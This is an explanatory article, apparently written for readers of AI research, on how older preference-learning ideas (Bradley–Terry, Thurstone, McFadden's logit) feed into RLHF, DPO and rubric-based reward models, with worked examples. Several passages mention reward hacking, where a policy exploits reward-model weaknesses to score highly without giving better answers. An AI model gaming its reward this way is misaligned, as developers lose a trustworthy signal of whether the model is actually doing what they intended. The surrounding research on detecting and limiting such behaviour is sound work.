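# Early Preference-Learning Ideas in Language-Model Training: What Persisted, What Was Reinvented and What Was Dropped

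## What came before, and how are language models trained on preferences now?

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, rankings or ratings. Psychologists developed mathematical models of it in the 1920s. Over the next fifty years, statisticians, economists and decision analysts each developed their own versions, and AI researchers later used it to train game-playing and control programs. Researchers first applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in 2019. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly.

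Researchers in the older fields worked on different problems and with different kinds of data, so some of their methods suited training language models on preferences better than others.

### Five older traditions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist, showed how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting. An observer repeatedly judges pairs of specimens and must choose one from each pair. The same observer sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to define his unit of measurement. Two specimens that an observer hardly ever confuses lie far apart on the scale, and two that split the judgments evenly lie at the same point. In the simplest version of his law, if 76 percent of judgments favor A over B, then A sits about one unit above B, where the unit is the typical fluctuation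 in how a single specimen strikes the observer. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), the statistician Bradley traces his own interest in such data to taste tests, where people judge best with few samples in front of them. In an example that he and Terry published in 1952, two judges each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet once in ten comparisons and the other chose it seven times in ten. The three diets looked much alike when the results were pooled, but the method included a test that could detect the difference between the judges.

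Economists wanted to forecast what people would choose. Around 1970, transport planners predicted traffic from flows between zones of a city. Daniel McFadden proposed modeling each traveler's choice instead, using survey data on cost, waiting time and distance to the bus stop. San Francisco was then building its BART rail system, so he could test the idea on a mode of transport that nobody there had yet used. McFadden recounts in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips, his team forecast 6.3 percent, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. The forecast used the random-utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest value after random noise is added to each value. The model uses data on people's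 choices, the options and the people choosing.

Decision analysts asked one person at a time what she valued, so that they could calculate which course of action would serve her best. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes assessing the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to weigh the risk of running short against the waste of blood that expired after 21 days. In another study in his survey, researchers built a separate safety scale for each of twenty Air Force pilots, based on cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at landing, then checked each scale against the pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations. Keeney considered putting numbers on preferences the weakest part of decision analysis, and he wanted methods that needed as few questions as possible. *Utility Assessment Methods*, a technical review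 from the same field, examines about two dozen ways of asking. AI researchers met the problem again in software that helps people choose products. Chen and Pu (2004), in *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods*, point out that users of this software start with incomplete preferences and can process only limited information. Asking fewer questions became a research subject of its own, called adaptive elicitation, which means choosing each question for what its answer is expected to reveal.

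Inverse reinforcement learning learns from demonstrations, without asking questions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, define the inverse problem as learning a reward function from an agent's behavior, citing a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. For instance, an analyst might use a driver's recorded routes to work out how many extra minutes the driver will accept to avoid a toll.

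Current practice developed directly from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people judge an agent's behavior as it learns because nobody can write down a good reward for the task. In an early system called TAMER, a person scored the agent's actions and the program learned a model of the reward from those scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as central to this history. They trained agents on Atari games, among other tasks. Their system chose pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior, and a person said which clip in each pair was better. A network called the reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. As the agent's behavior changed, it produced new clips to compare. Language-model training now uses most of the same method, but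 people compare written answers instead of clips.

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) now covers much of this as one subject, with successive chapters on random-utility models, choosing informative questions and training language models. Most of these fields developed in separate academic departments, and as recently as 2022 an engineer at an AI lab could have learned to train language models on preferences without having studied the earlier fields.

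### One question through the training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A person asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A laboratory would more often compare answers from versions of its own model, but this pair can illustrate each stage of training.

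The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network learns a great deal this way but doesn't develop a habit of answering questions. Lambert gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues into online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Asked about the president of South Africa, a pretrained model might give the name or write a list of more quiz questions.

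Next, the developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. For example, someone might write a correct reply about Ramaphosa. The training objective is the same as before, but it usually covers only the words of the answer, so the model learns to reply rather than imitate the person asking. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 demonstrations, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

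Next, people called annotators compare two answers to a prompt and say which is better. Data is collected in this form mainly because recognizing the better answer is much easier than writing it. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that goes with the textbook, shows interfaces ranging from a single thumbs-up to the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. In practice, nearly every team then reduces the judgment to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. For the South African question, the training record would hold the prompt, the Ramaphosa answer marked as chosen and the Zuma answer marked as rejected. The record would be the same whether the annotator cared about the outdated fact, the polite caution or just the length.

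Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a network whose scores for answers predict annotators' choices. They usually start with a language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 and the Zuma answer 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The formula then gives a probability of about 77 percent that an annotator would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Since the annotator did choose it, training widens the gap between the scores a little. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

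In the last stage the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Write π₀ for the starting model, the one that came out of fine-tuning, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

**E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]**

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers, taken over the training prompts. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model favors answers that the old one rarely gave. The number τ sets the price of drift. (Many authors, Lambert among them, write β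 for it. In models of human choice β usually means something else, the reliability with which a person picks the better option, so τ is the safer letter.)

A toy calculation shows how strongly τ affects the trained model. Suppose only the two answers exist, the starting model gives Ramaphosa with probability 0.6 and Zuma with probability 0.4, and the scores are again 1.4 and 0.2. With τ = 10, the best policy under this objective answers Ramaphosa 63 percent of the time, so training barely changes the model. With τ = 1, it answers Ramaphosa 83 percent of the time, and with τ = 0.1, it almost never answers Zuma.

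Reward models are often wrong about some answers, and a small τ looks best in this example because the reward model happens to be right. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against the policy exploiting the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. The policy can do this because the annotator's two original answers are no longer used at this stage. Instead, the policy writes new answers, possibly of a kind no annotator has seen, and the annotator's judgments affect training only through the reward model's scores for those answers.

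Engineers commonly solve the problem with proximal policy optimization, which limits the size of each update. The setting is simpler than an Atari game because the whole answer counts as a single action and does not determine which prompt comes next.

Later methods alter one stage or another. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It is derived from the objective above and raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. Lambert reports that DPO had little visible effect until late 2023, when a lower learning rate made it work for two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

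AI-generated labels enter one step earlier, at the comparison, where another language model replaces the annotator. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method for training Claude, is the best-known case. Some comparisons need neither a human nor a model as judge. Lambert describes a method for teaching models to follow instructions in which a model is asked to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase and once without. A few lines of code check the result, and the lowercase answer is recorded as chosen.

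Verifiable rewards replace r(x, y) with an automatic check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. For the South African question, a program could check for the name Ramaphosa but could not judge whether the added caution was helpful or tiresome. Developers still need preferences for questions of that kind, so they tend to combine the two types of reward. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly on verifiable problems with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was instead trained mainly on verifiable problems at large scale, and reward models for general preferences were added only near the end.

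By 2026 the published recipes had changed again. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were each trained in two stages. Several specialist models are first trained separately for different skills, and then a final model learns from all of them at once. Kimi K3 has nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten. Learning from human comparisons is now one of several components, and its share of the total effort has probably shrunk, though no laboratory has published a figure that would show whether it has.

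### Persisted, reinvented, dropped

An older idea may have persisted in this pipeline, been reinvented or been dropped. It *persisted* if developers still use it and know where it came from. Showing this requires both a published account of training that includes the technique and a trail of citations from that account, or from the work it relies on, back to the original.

An idea was *reinvented* if it is in use again after someone worked it out afresh. The later version must closely match the earlier one, with either the same mathematics or the same procedure under another name. A general similarity is not enough, because almost any two methods that learn from choices are similar in some general way. If the later paper also does not cite the earlier work, or cites it only for another purpose, the idea was probably reinvented, although a missing citation does not prove that nobody had read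 the original.

The third verdict, *dropped*, means that a technique does not appear in published large-scale training. One credible report from a laboratory that had used the technique to train a major model would overturn this verdict, but a small academic experiment would not.

This last conclusion is the weakest of the three, because it rests on what laboratories haven't reported, and they leave a great deal unreported. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Both practices have improved since then, mainly among makers of open models. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of training after pretraining, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of human preference data published with the method of collecting it. Some of the secrecy is contractual.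 Specialist firms supply many of the annotators, under contracts that typically cost about half a million dollars and often forbid the buyer to release some of the data. Developers rarely publish their written instructions to annotators. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and keeps it online.

If no published account of how ChatGPT or Claude learned from comparisons mentions an old technique, the labs probably didn't use it. How safe that conclusion is depends on the technique. A special method for choosing annotators' questions could stay confidential under a data contract for years. A replacement for the reward model would be harder to hide, since engineers change employers and open-model teams try to copy whatever works.

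## Why do reward models still use the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula?

Bradley and Terry gave every item in a comparison a positive strength p, and put the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Engineers who train reward models write the strength as p = e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

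**P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))**

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

### Where the curve comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from the random-utility model. An annotator reads answer A and perceives its value as r_A + ε_A, where ε_A is a random error due to haste, fatigue or mood. She perceives answer B as r_B + ε_B and picks the answer with the higher perceived value. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the logistic formula follows if the two errors are drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve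 with a longer tail on the high side. A Gumbel error falls below a value t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The annotator picks A when ε_B is less than d + ε_A. If ε_A happens to equal t, the chance of this is exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over all the values t can take, with the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) as the weight, gives

**∫ e^(−t) · exp( −e^(−t) · (1 + e^(−d)) ) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)**

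The integral becomes an elementary one after the substitution u = e^(−t).

Gumbel errors are a convenient assumption. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors instead, and nothing known about annotators favors one over the other. For most pairs the choice hardly matters. If annotators prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, Gumbel errors imply that they prefer A to C 88 percent of the time, and normal errors imply 89 percent. A laboratory would need thousands of judgments on the same three answers to tell the two apart. The assumption that errors are independent causes more trouble, and econometricians had worked on that problem for decades.

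### From the formula to the training loss

At the start of training, developers have labels but no scores. They fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the labels that annotators actually gave are as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor σ(gap) per comparison. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximizing into minimizing. Each comparison then contributes

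**loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )**

Some papers print log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) instead, which Lambert shows to be the same quantity.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. It then predicts a 73 percent chance that an annotator will pick A. If she picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so the prediction and both losses don't change.

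Each label changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the other label. A label for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If annotators split 73 to 27 on pairs like this one, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. A more confident model, with a gap of 3, would have an average loss of 0.86 on the same labels instead of 0.58, because its loss would be only 0.05 on labels for A but 3.05 on labels for B.

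As with the added 5, developers could add any amount that depends only on the prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, without changing the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, and proves that they predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy under the objective with the KL penalty. The ambiguity therefore does no harm when the language model trains on the scores, but it does make a single score meaningless. A 7 for a poem and a 6 for tax advice do not show that the poem is the better answer, because the two scores belong to different prompts. Liu and colleagues recommend either normalizing the scores or reading them only as rankings.

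### Why DPO keeps the assumption

DPO has no separate reward model, so one might expect it to have escaped the formula. The derivation shows otherwise. It begins with the objective that RLHF maximizes, the average reward minus τ times the drift from the starting model π₀. For each prompt x, this objective has an exact solution:

**π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)**

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and a real language model has far too many possible answers to add up.

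Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

**r(x,y) = τ · log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + τ · log Z(x)**

The last term depends only on the prompt, and a quantity of that kind drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is

**P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( τ · log( π\*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − τ · log( π\*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )**

The right-hand side is computable because it consists of the probabilities that two language models assign to two known answers. Replacing π\* with the model being trained and applying maximum likelihood as before gives the DPO loss.

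The two answers about South Africa's president provide a check. With τ = 1 and scores of 1.4 and 0.2, the best policy raised the Ramaphosa answer from 60 percent to 83.3 percent and lowered the Zuma answer from 40 percent to 16.7 percent. The implicit scores are therefore log(83.3/60) = 0.33 and log(16.7/40) = −0.87. Each is lower than the reward model's score by log Z(x), which is 1.07. The gap between them is still 1.2, so the formula again predicts that 77 percent of annotators would choose Ramaphosa.

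DPO fits what Rafailov and colleagues call a "reparametrized Bradley-Terry model". It removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning loop, and in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters it matched or beat the older method on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. DPO keeps the older method's assumption about how annotators choose, and if that assumption is wrong, the error now affects the language model directly.

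Thurstone's curve would have worked here too, because Z(x) cancels out of any formula that uses only the score gap. Rafailov and colleagues call Bradley–Terry "a popular choice" and extend the derivation to Plackett–Luce models, which handle rankings of several answers.

### Explanations for its survival

Convenience is a large part of the reason. Predicting which of two answers an annotator picked is ordinary classification, and machine-learning software already had fast, reliable routines for that. Liu and colleagues show that if developers freeze the language model and train only the new output layer, reward learning becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the network's internal representations of the two answers. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, each representation has 4,096 numbers. In practice developers train the whole network, but the loss stays the same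 and takes up one line in Lambert's code. However, a classifier built on Thurstone's curve would scale just as well. Convenience therefore explains why laboratories model score gaps, but it explains why they use the logistic curve only in that this curve was the default.

The formula also requires annotators to say only which answer is better, not by how much. Two people who prefer the same answers therefore produce the same data, even if one considers every difference slight and the other considers every difference huge. This advantage matters less when a developer has graded judgments and wants to use them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset records helpfulness from 1 to 5 and strength of preference from 1 to 6, and the company now trains on those numbers directly.

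Another statistical argument for the formula is that it tolerates noise. The 73-to-27 calculation supports this for random slips, because contradictory labels keep the score gap at a sensible size. But the formula doesn't correct for consistent biases, so if an annotator always picks the longer answer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The standard loss also has no term for each annotator's reliability, so careless labels count as much as careful ones. It also combines the labels of people who want different things into one set of scores.

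None of these arguments singles out the logistic curve. One theoretical argument does, but it fits this case badly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) examines the exponential rule for choosing among several options, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. The psychologist Luce published a derivation of this rule from first principles in 1959. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. In Pitis's version, the odds depend only on the gap between the two values. With three options, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. The function that turns gaps into odds must therefore turn sums of gaps into products of odds, and among increasing functions only exponentials do that.

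This constraint disappears with two options because, as Pitis points out, any increasing function of the gap then satisfies the condition. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, so the derivation supports the logistic curve only if one also assumes that they would satisfy the condition when choosing from a longer list. Pitis adds that reinforcement-learning researchers adopted the exponential rule without an axiomatic justification and have seldom cited the work that offers one. This is roughly what one would expect if the formula persisted through inertia, though that is hard to prove.

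Some experiments also have the formula built in, which makes its faults harder to find. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set out to reduce the number of labels that RLHF needs, using simulated annotators. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability, and the program draws a choice at random with that probability. A version of Google's much smaller Gemma model learns from these choices, using a reward model with the same formula. The final test also uses the formula, because the win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the original model's, over 1,000 prompts.

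Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's choices are more complex than the behavior of the small models in training, so their results are more likely to carry over to people. That is a reasonable defense of the simulator's scores but not of its errors, which follow exactly the formula built into the learner. The experiment can therefore show how fast a method learns when errors follow that formula, but not what happens when people err in some other way.

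### What sets the reward now

The formula persisted, and both the DPO paper and the DeepMind paper cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 article. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models. His claim covers the whole field, including small teams that adapt open models. Every recipe that uses DPO also uses the formula, as in the preference stage of Tülu 3. The technical reports on several of the largest open models, however, describe a shift to other kinds of reward for much of their training.

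Automatic checks have replaced the annotator wherever an answer can be checked. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then a stage for software engineering, and finally RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards "now a standard stage of post-training". *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller model, describes an elaborate check for an office assistant with five databases and 26 tools, which compares the databases at the end of a task with the correct result. A cruder check in the same report rewards a summary for exactly matching a required format template, regardless of its content. Neither check uses Bradley–Terry, because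 nobody is choosing between answers.

For conversation, which is harder to check, NVIDIA has replaced the Bradley–Terry reward model with what it calls a generative reward model. This is a language model that reads a conversation and two candidate answers and writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies as evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

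NVIDIA built its generative reward model from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The training data combined HelpSteer3, part of a public collection of votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and synthetic examples about safety. The model learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

**R = −10 · F − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|**

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The P's are the model's predictions for the two helpfulness scores and the ranking, and the G's are the recorded values. Suppose annotators scored two answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3. The model is off by one on the second score and on the ranking, so R is −2.

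This calculation doesn't use the logistic curve, and the scores can no longer be shifted freely. A model that predicted everything correctly and then added 1 to both helpfulness scores would lose two points. But the data still come largely from people judging pairs, and the model still reads two answers at a time. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, before adjustments for length, and the ranking is used only to break ties. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses the same kind of reward model, compares all pairs.

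*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on NVIDIA's larger model, says that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that "substantial failure cases still remain" even with a generative one. In response, NVIDIA built a bigger reward model from Ultra itself and used more training data. This reward model also accepts written principles and judges the two answers against each of them. When tests reveal a weakness in the chat model, engineers can change the principles without retraining the reward model.

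A rubric takes this further by listing criteria for a good answer, often written for one prompt. A language model acting as judge scores the answer on each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on AI agents that research a question and write a report, gives a simple version. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program divides each score by 4 and averages the results, weighted by importance. For the question about South Africa, a rubric might give weight 3 to naming the current president and weight 1 to advising the reader to check recent sources. An answer that scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second gets (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric makes up half of the total reward, and formatting, citations and use of search make up the rest.

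NVIDIA moved in this direction within a few months. For Ultra, it trained the policy on only the reward model's overall score. For the next generation, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using the mean of the per-rubric scores instead. The training also compares each answer with one fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, rather than with the policy's other answers. It still includes newly collected preference data.

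Other developers report similar mixtures. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek uses rubrics with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers wrote criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

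Human comparisons can also shape the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge two answers by it. Both models receive a reward when the judge picks the answer marked as better in a preference dataset. The system learns which criteria to apply without a logistic curve.

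Little is known about how much each kind of reward contributes to a finished model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* says that the use of rubrics in production is often only partially documented. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* notes that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, which shows the effect of the mixture but not of each dataset in it.

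OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the loss they use to train the reward models for their current chatbots. For the DeepMind simulator, Google researchers used a Gemini-based reward model trained on human feedback and converted its scores to probabilities with the 1952 formula. This is only a small clue, because the simulator was a research setup and does not show whether the production training of Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude still uses the formula.

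## What did econometrics already know about choice data that reward modeling left out?

McFadden's multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to any number of options. If option i has value V_i, the probability that someone chooses it is e^(V_i) divided by the sum of e^(V_j) over all the options. McFadden and later economists used the model to answer questions that reward-model designers rarely ask, and they learned when it fails.

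### What McFadden added

Bradley and Terry gave each hog diet its own strength, so their method couldn't rate a diet whose pork the judges had not tasted. McFadden calculated each option's value from measured attributes such as cost and travel time, which let him forecast BART ridership before the trains ran. A reward model likewise computes its score from the text, so it can score an answer that no annotator has seen.

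McFadden's attributes also had names and units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute of travel lowers a trip's value by 0.04 and each dollar lowers it by 0.4. Ten minutes then matter as much as one dollar, so the traveler values time at $6 an hour. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies the same calculation to a language model, fitting a multinomial logit to its choices and using the coefficients to work out what it would pay for a given feature. A reward model's scores can't be broken down this way, because they depend on thousands of unnamed numbers inside the network. Rubrics name their criteria, but the weights usually come from whoever writes the rubric, whereas McFadden estimated his from people's choices.

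Kallus, of Netflix and Cornell, notes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) that McFadden's framework was also meant for estimating welfare, meaning how much better off people are when their options change. Under the logit formula, the expected value of a person's best option is log Σ e^(V_j), plus a constant. Suppose a commuter has only a bus worth −2, and the city opens a train line worth −1. The logarithm rises from −2 to −0.69, a gain of 1.31. Since a dollar is worth 0.4 units, the line is worth about $3.30 per trip.

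RLHF has no price in it, so its scores can't be converted into a common unit across people or prompts. Economists can still analyze its welfare effects theoretically. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) concludes that RLHF raises welfare when the training objective is stable and matches what users want. When objectives differ or shift, training toward one fixed weighting leaves users with less flexibility.

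Finally, econometricians test whether the formula fits. In a well-known method that Hausman and McFadden published in 1984, an analyst estimates the coefficients on the full set of options, drops one option along with the people who chose it, and estimates them again. If the formula holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by sampling error. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an economics paper on the models' own preferences, cites this test. Developers more often check a reward model by counting how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. That count depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it can stay high even when the formula is wrong.

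### Two answers that are nearly the same

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a dinner idea and gets two answers, lentil soup and roast chicken, and people split evenly between them. The logit formula fits this with equal scores. If a third answer repeats the chicken suggestion with a few words changed, people who want soup still choose soup, and people who want chicken choose either version, so the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent. The formula, given three equal scores, predicts a third each.

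Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem, in which commuters split evenly between driving and a red bus until the operator adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The formula fails because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Luce's derivation. The dinner example violates that condition, since adding a third answer moved the odds of soup against the original chicken answer from 1:1 to 2:1. In random-utility terms, the formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Someone who feels like chicken tonight will rate both chicken answers higher, so the errors for those two answers are correlated. The formula also overstates welfare gains. It implies that a bus commuter gains log 2, or 0.69 units, from a second bus that differs only in color, which comes to $1.73 a trip.

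McFadden's remedy, published in 1978, was the nested logit. The analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests and gives each nest a number μ between 0 and 1, which is smaller the more the errors within the nest move together. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on travel choices, prints the formula. With the same μ for every nest it reads

**P(i) = ( e^(V_i/μ) / S_k ) · ( S_k^μ / Σ_l S_l^μ ), where S_k = Σ e^(V_j/μ) over the options j in nest k**

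The first factor is the probability of choosing option i within nest k, and the second is the probability of choosing nest k. If all three dinner answers have value 0, the soup nest has S = 1 and the chicken nest has S = 2, so soup's share is 1 / (1 + 2^μ). With μ = 1 the share is a third, as in the ordinary logit. With μ = 0.2 it is 47 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as μ approaches 0.

The extra parameters improve predictions on ordinary choice data. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) compares the two models on 160 samples drawn from several datasets. On held-out choices, the nested version fitted better in 154 samples, with an average gain of 8.2 percent in log-likelihood. The gain on the data used for estimation was almost the same, 8.1 percent, so the nests were probably capturing real patterns of substitution rather than noise.

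Annotators usually see only two answers, and for soup against chicken the nested and ordinary formulas give identical probabilities. They differ when comparisons overlap. Suppose the chicken answer ties with soup and a reworded version of it is better by 0.2. Because the errors for the two chicken answers largely cancel, the gap between them becomes 0.2/0.2 = 1 in a nested model with μ = 0.2, and 73 percent of annotators pick the better wording. Only 55 percent pick it over soup. Bradley–Terry can't produce both figures, because it implies that if 73 percent prefer the new wording to the old, 73 percent also prefer it to soup. The error can't be detected in a dataset with one isolated pair per prompt.

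Larger errors appear when people choose from a list. If a developer showed annotators all three dinner answers, recorded the 50–25–25 split and fitted the ordinary formula, soup would score log 2 = 0.69 higher than either chicken answer. With τ = 1 and a starting model that suggests soup and chicken equally often, the trained model would suggest soup twice as often as chicken, although people like them equally. The chicken answers lose points only because there are two of them. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes the argument more generally, using the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" as an example. Human preferences over text violate the assumption because any message has near-equivalents, but the preference estimates in RLHF satisfy it. The paper warns that this mismatch can create incentives to generate undesirable messages.

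Choosing among many answers by score raises a similar problem. A rule that picks each answer with probability proportional to e^r would treat every wording of the chicken suggestion as a separate option, and with a thousand wordings it would hardly ever suggest soup. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this particular mistake by keeping the trained model close to the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model spreads 50 percent over a thousand chicken wordings and all answers score the same, chicken stays at 50 percent. Pitis makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning in general, where the independence assumption suits an agent whose actions are separate but fails when some of them are redundant.

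The penalty does not correct errors in the scores themselves, however. When annotators disagree, near-duplicates can distort the scores even if all the data are pairwise comparisons.

### When annotators want different things

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit of value, 40 percent prefer answer B by 5 units, and nobody makes mistakes. Then 60 percent of the labels favor A, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. But B is better for people on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The labels don't show this because they record which answer each person prefers but not by how much.

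Mistakes can help a little here, because people with weak preferences make more of them. If each annotator chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60 percent would pick A only 73 percent of the time and the 40 percent would almost never pick it. A would then get 44 percent of the labels and B would win. But mistakes can't be relied on to do this. With a 70–30 split, A gets 51 percent of the labels even though B is still better on average by 0.8.

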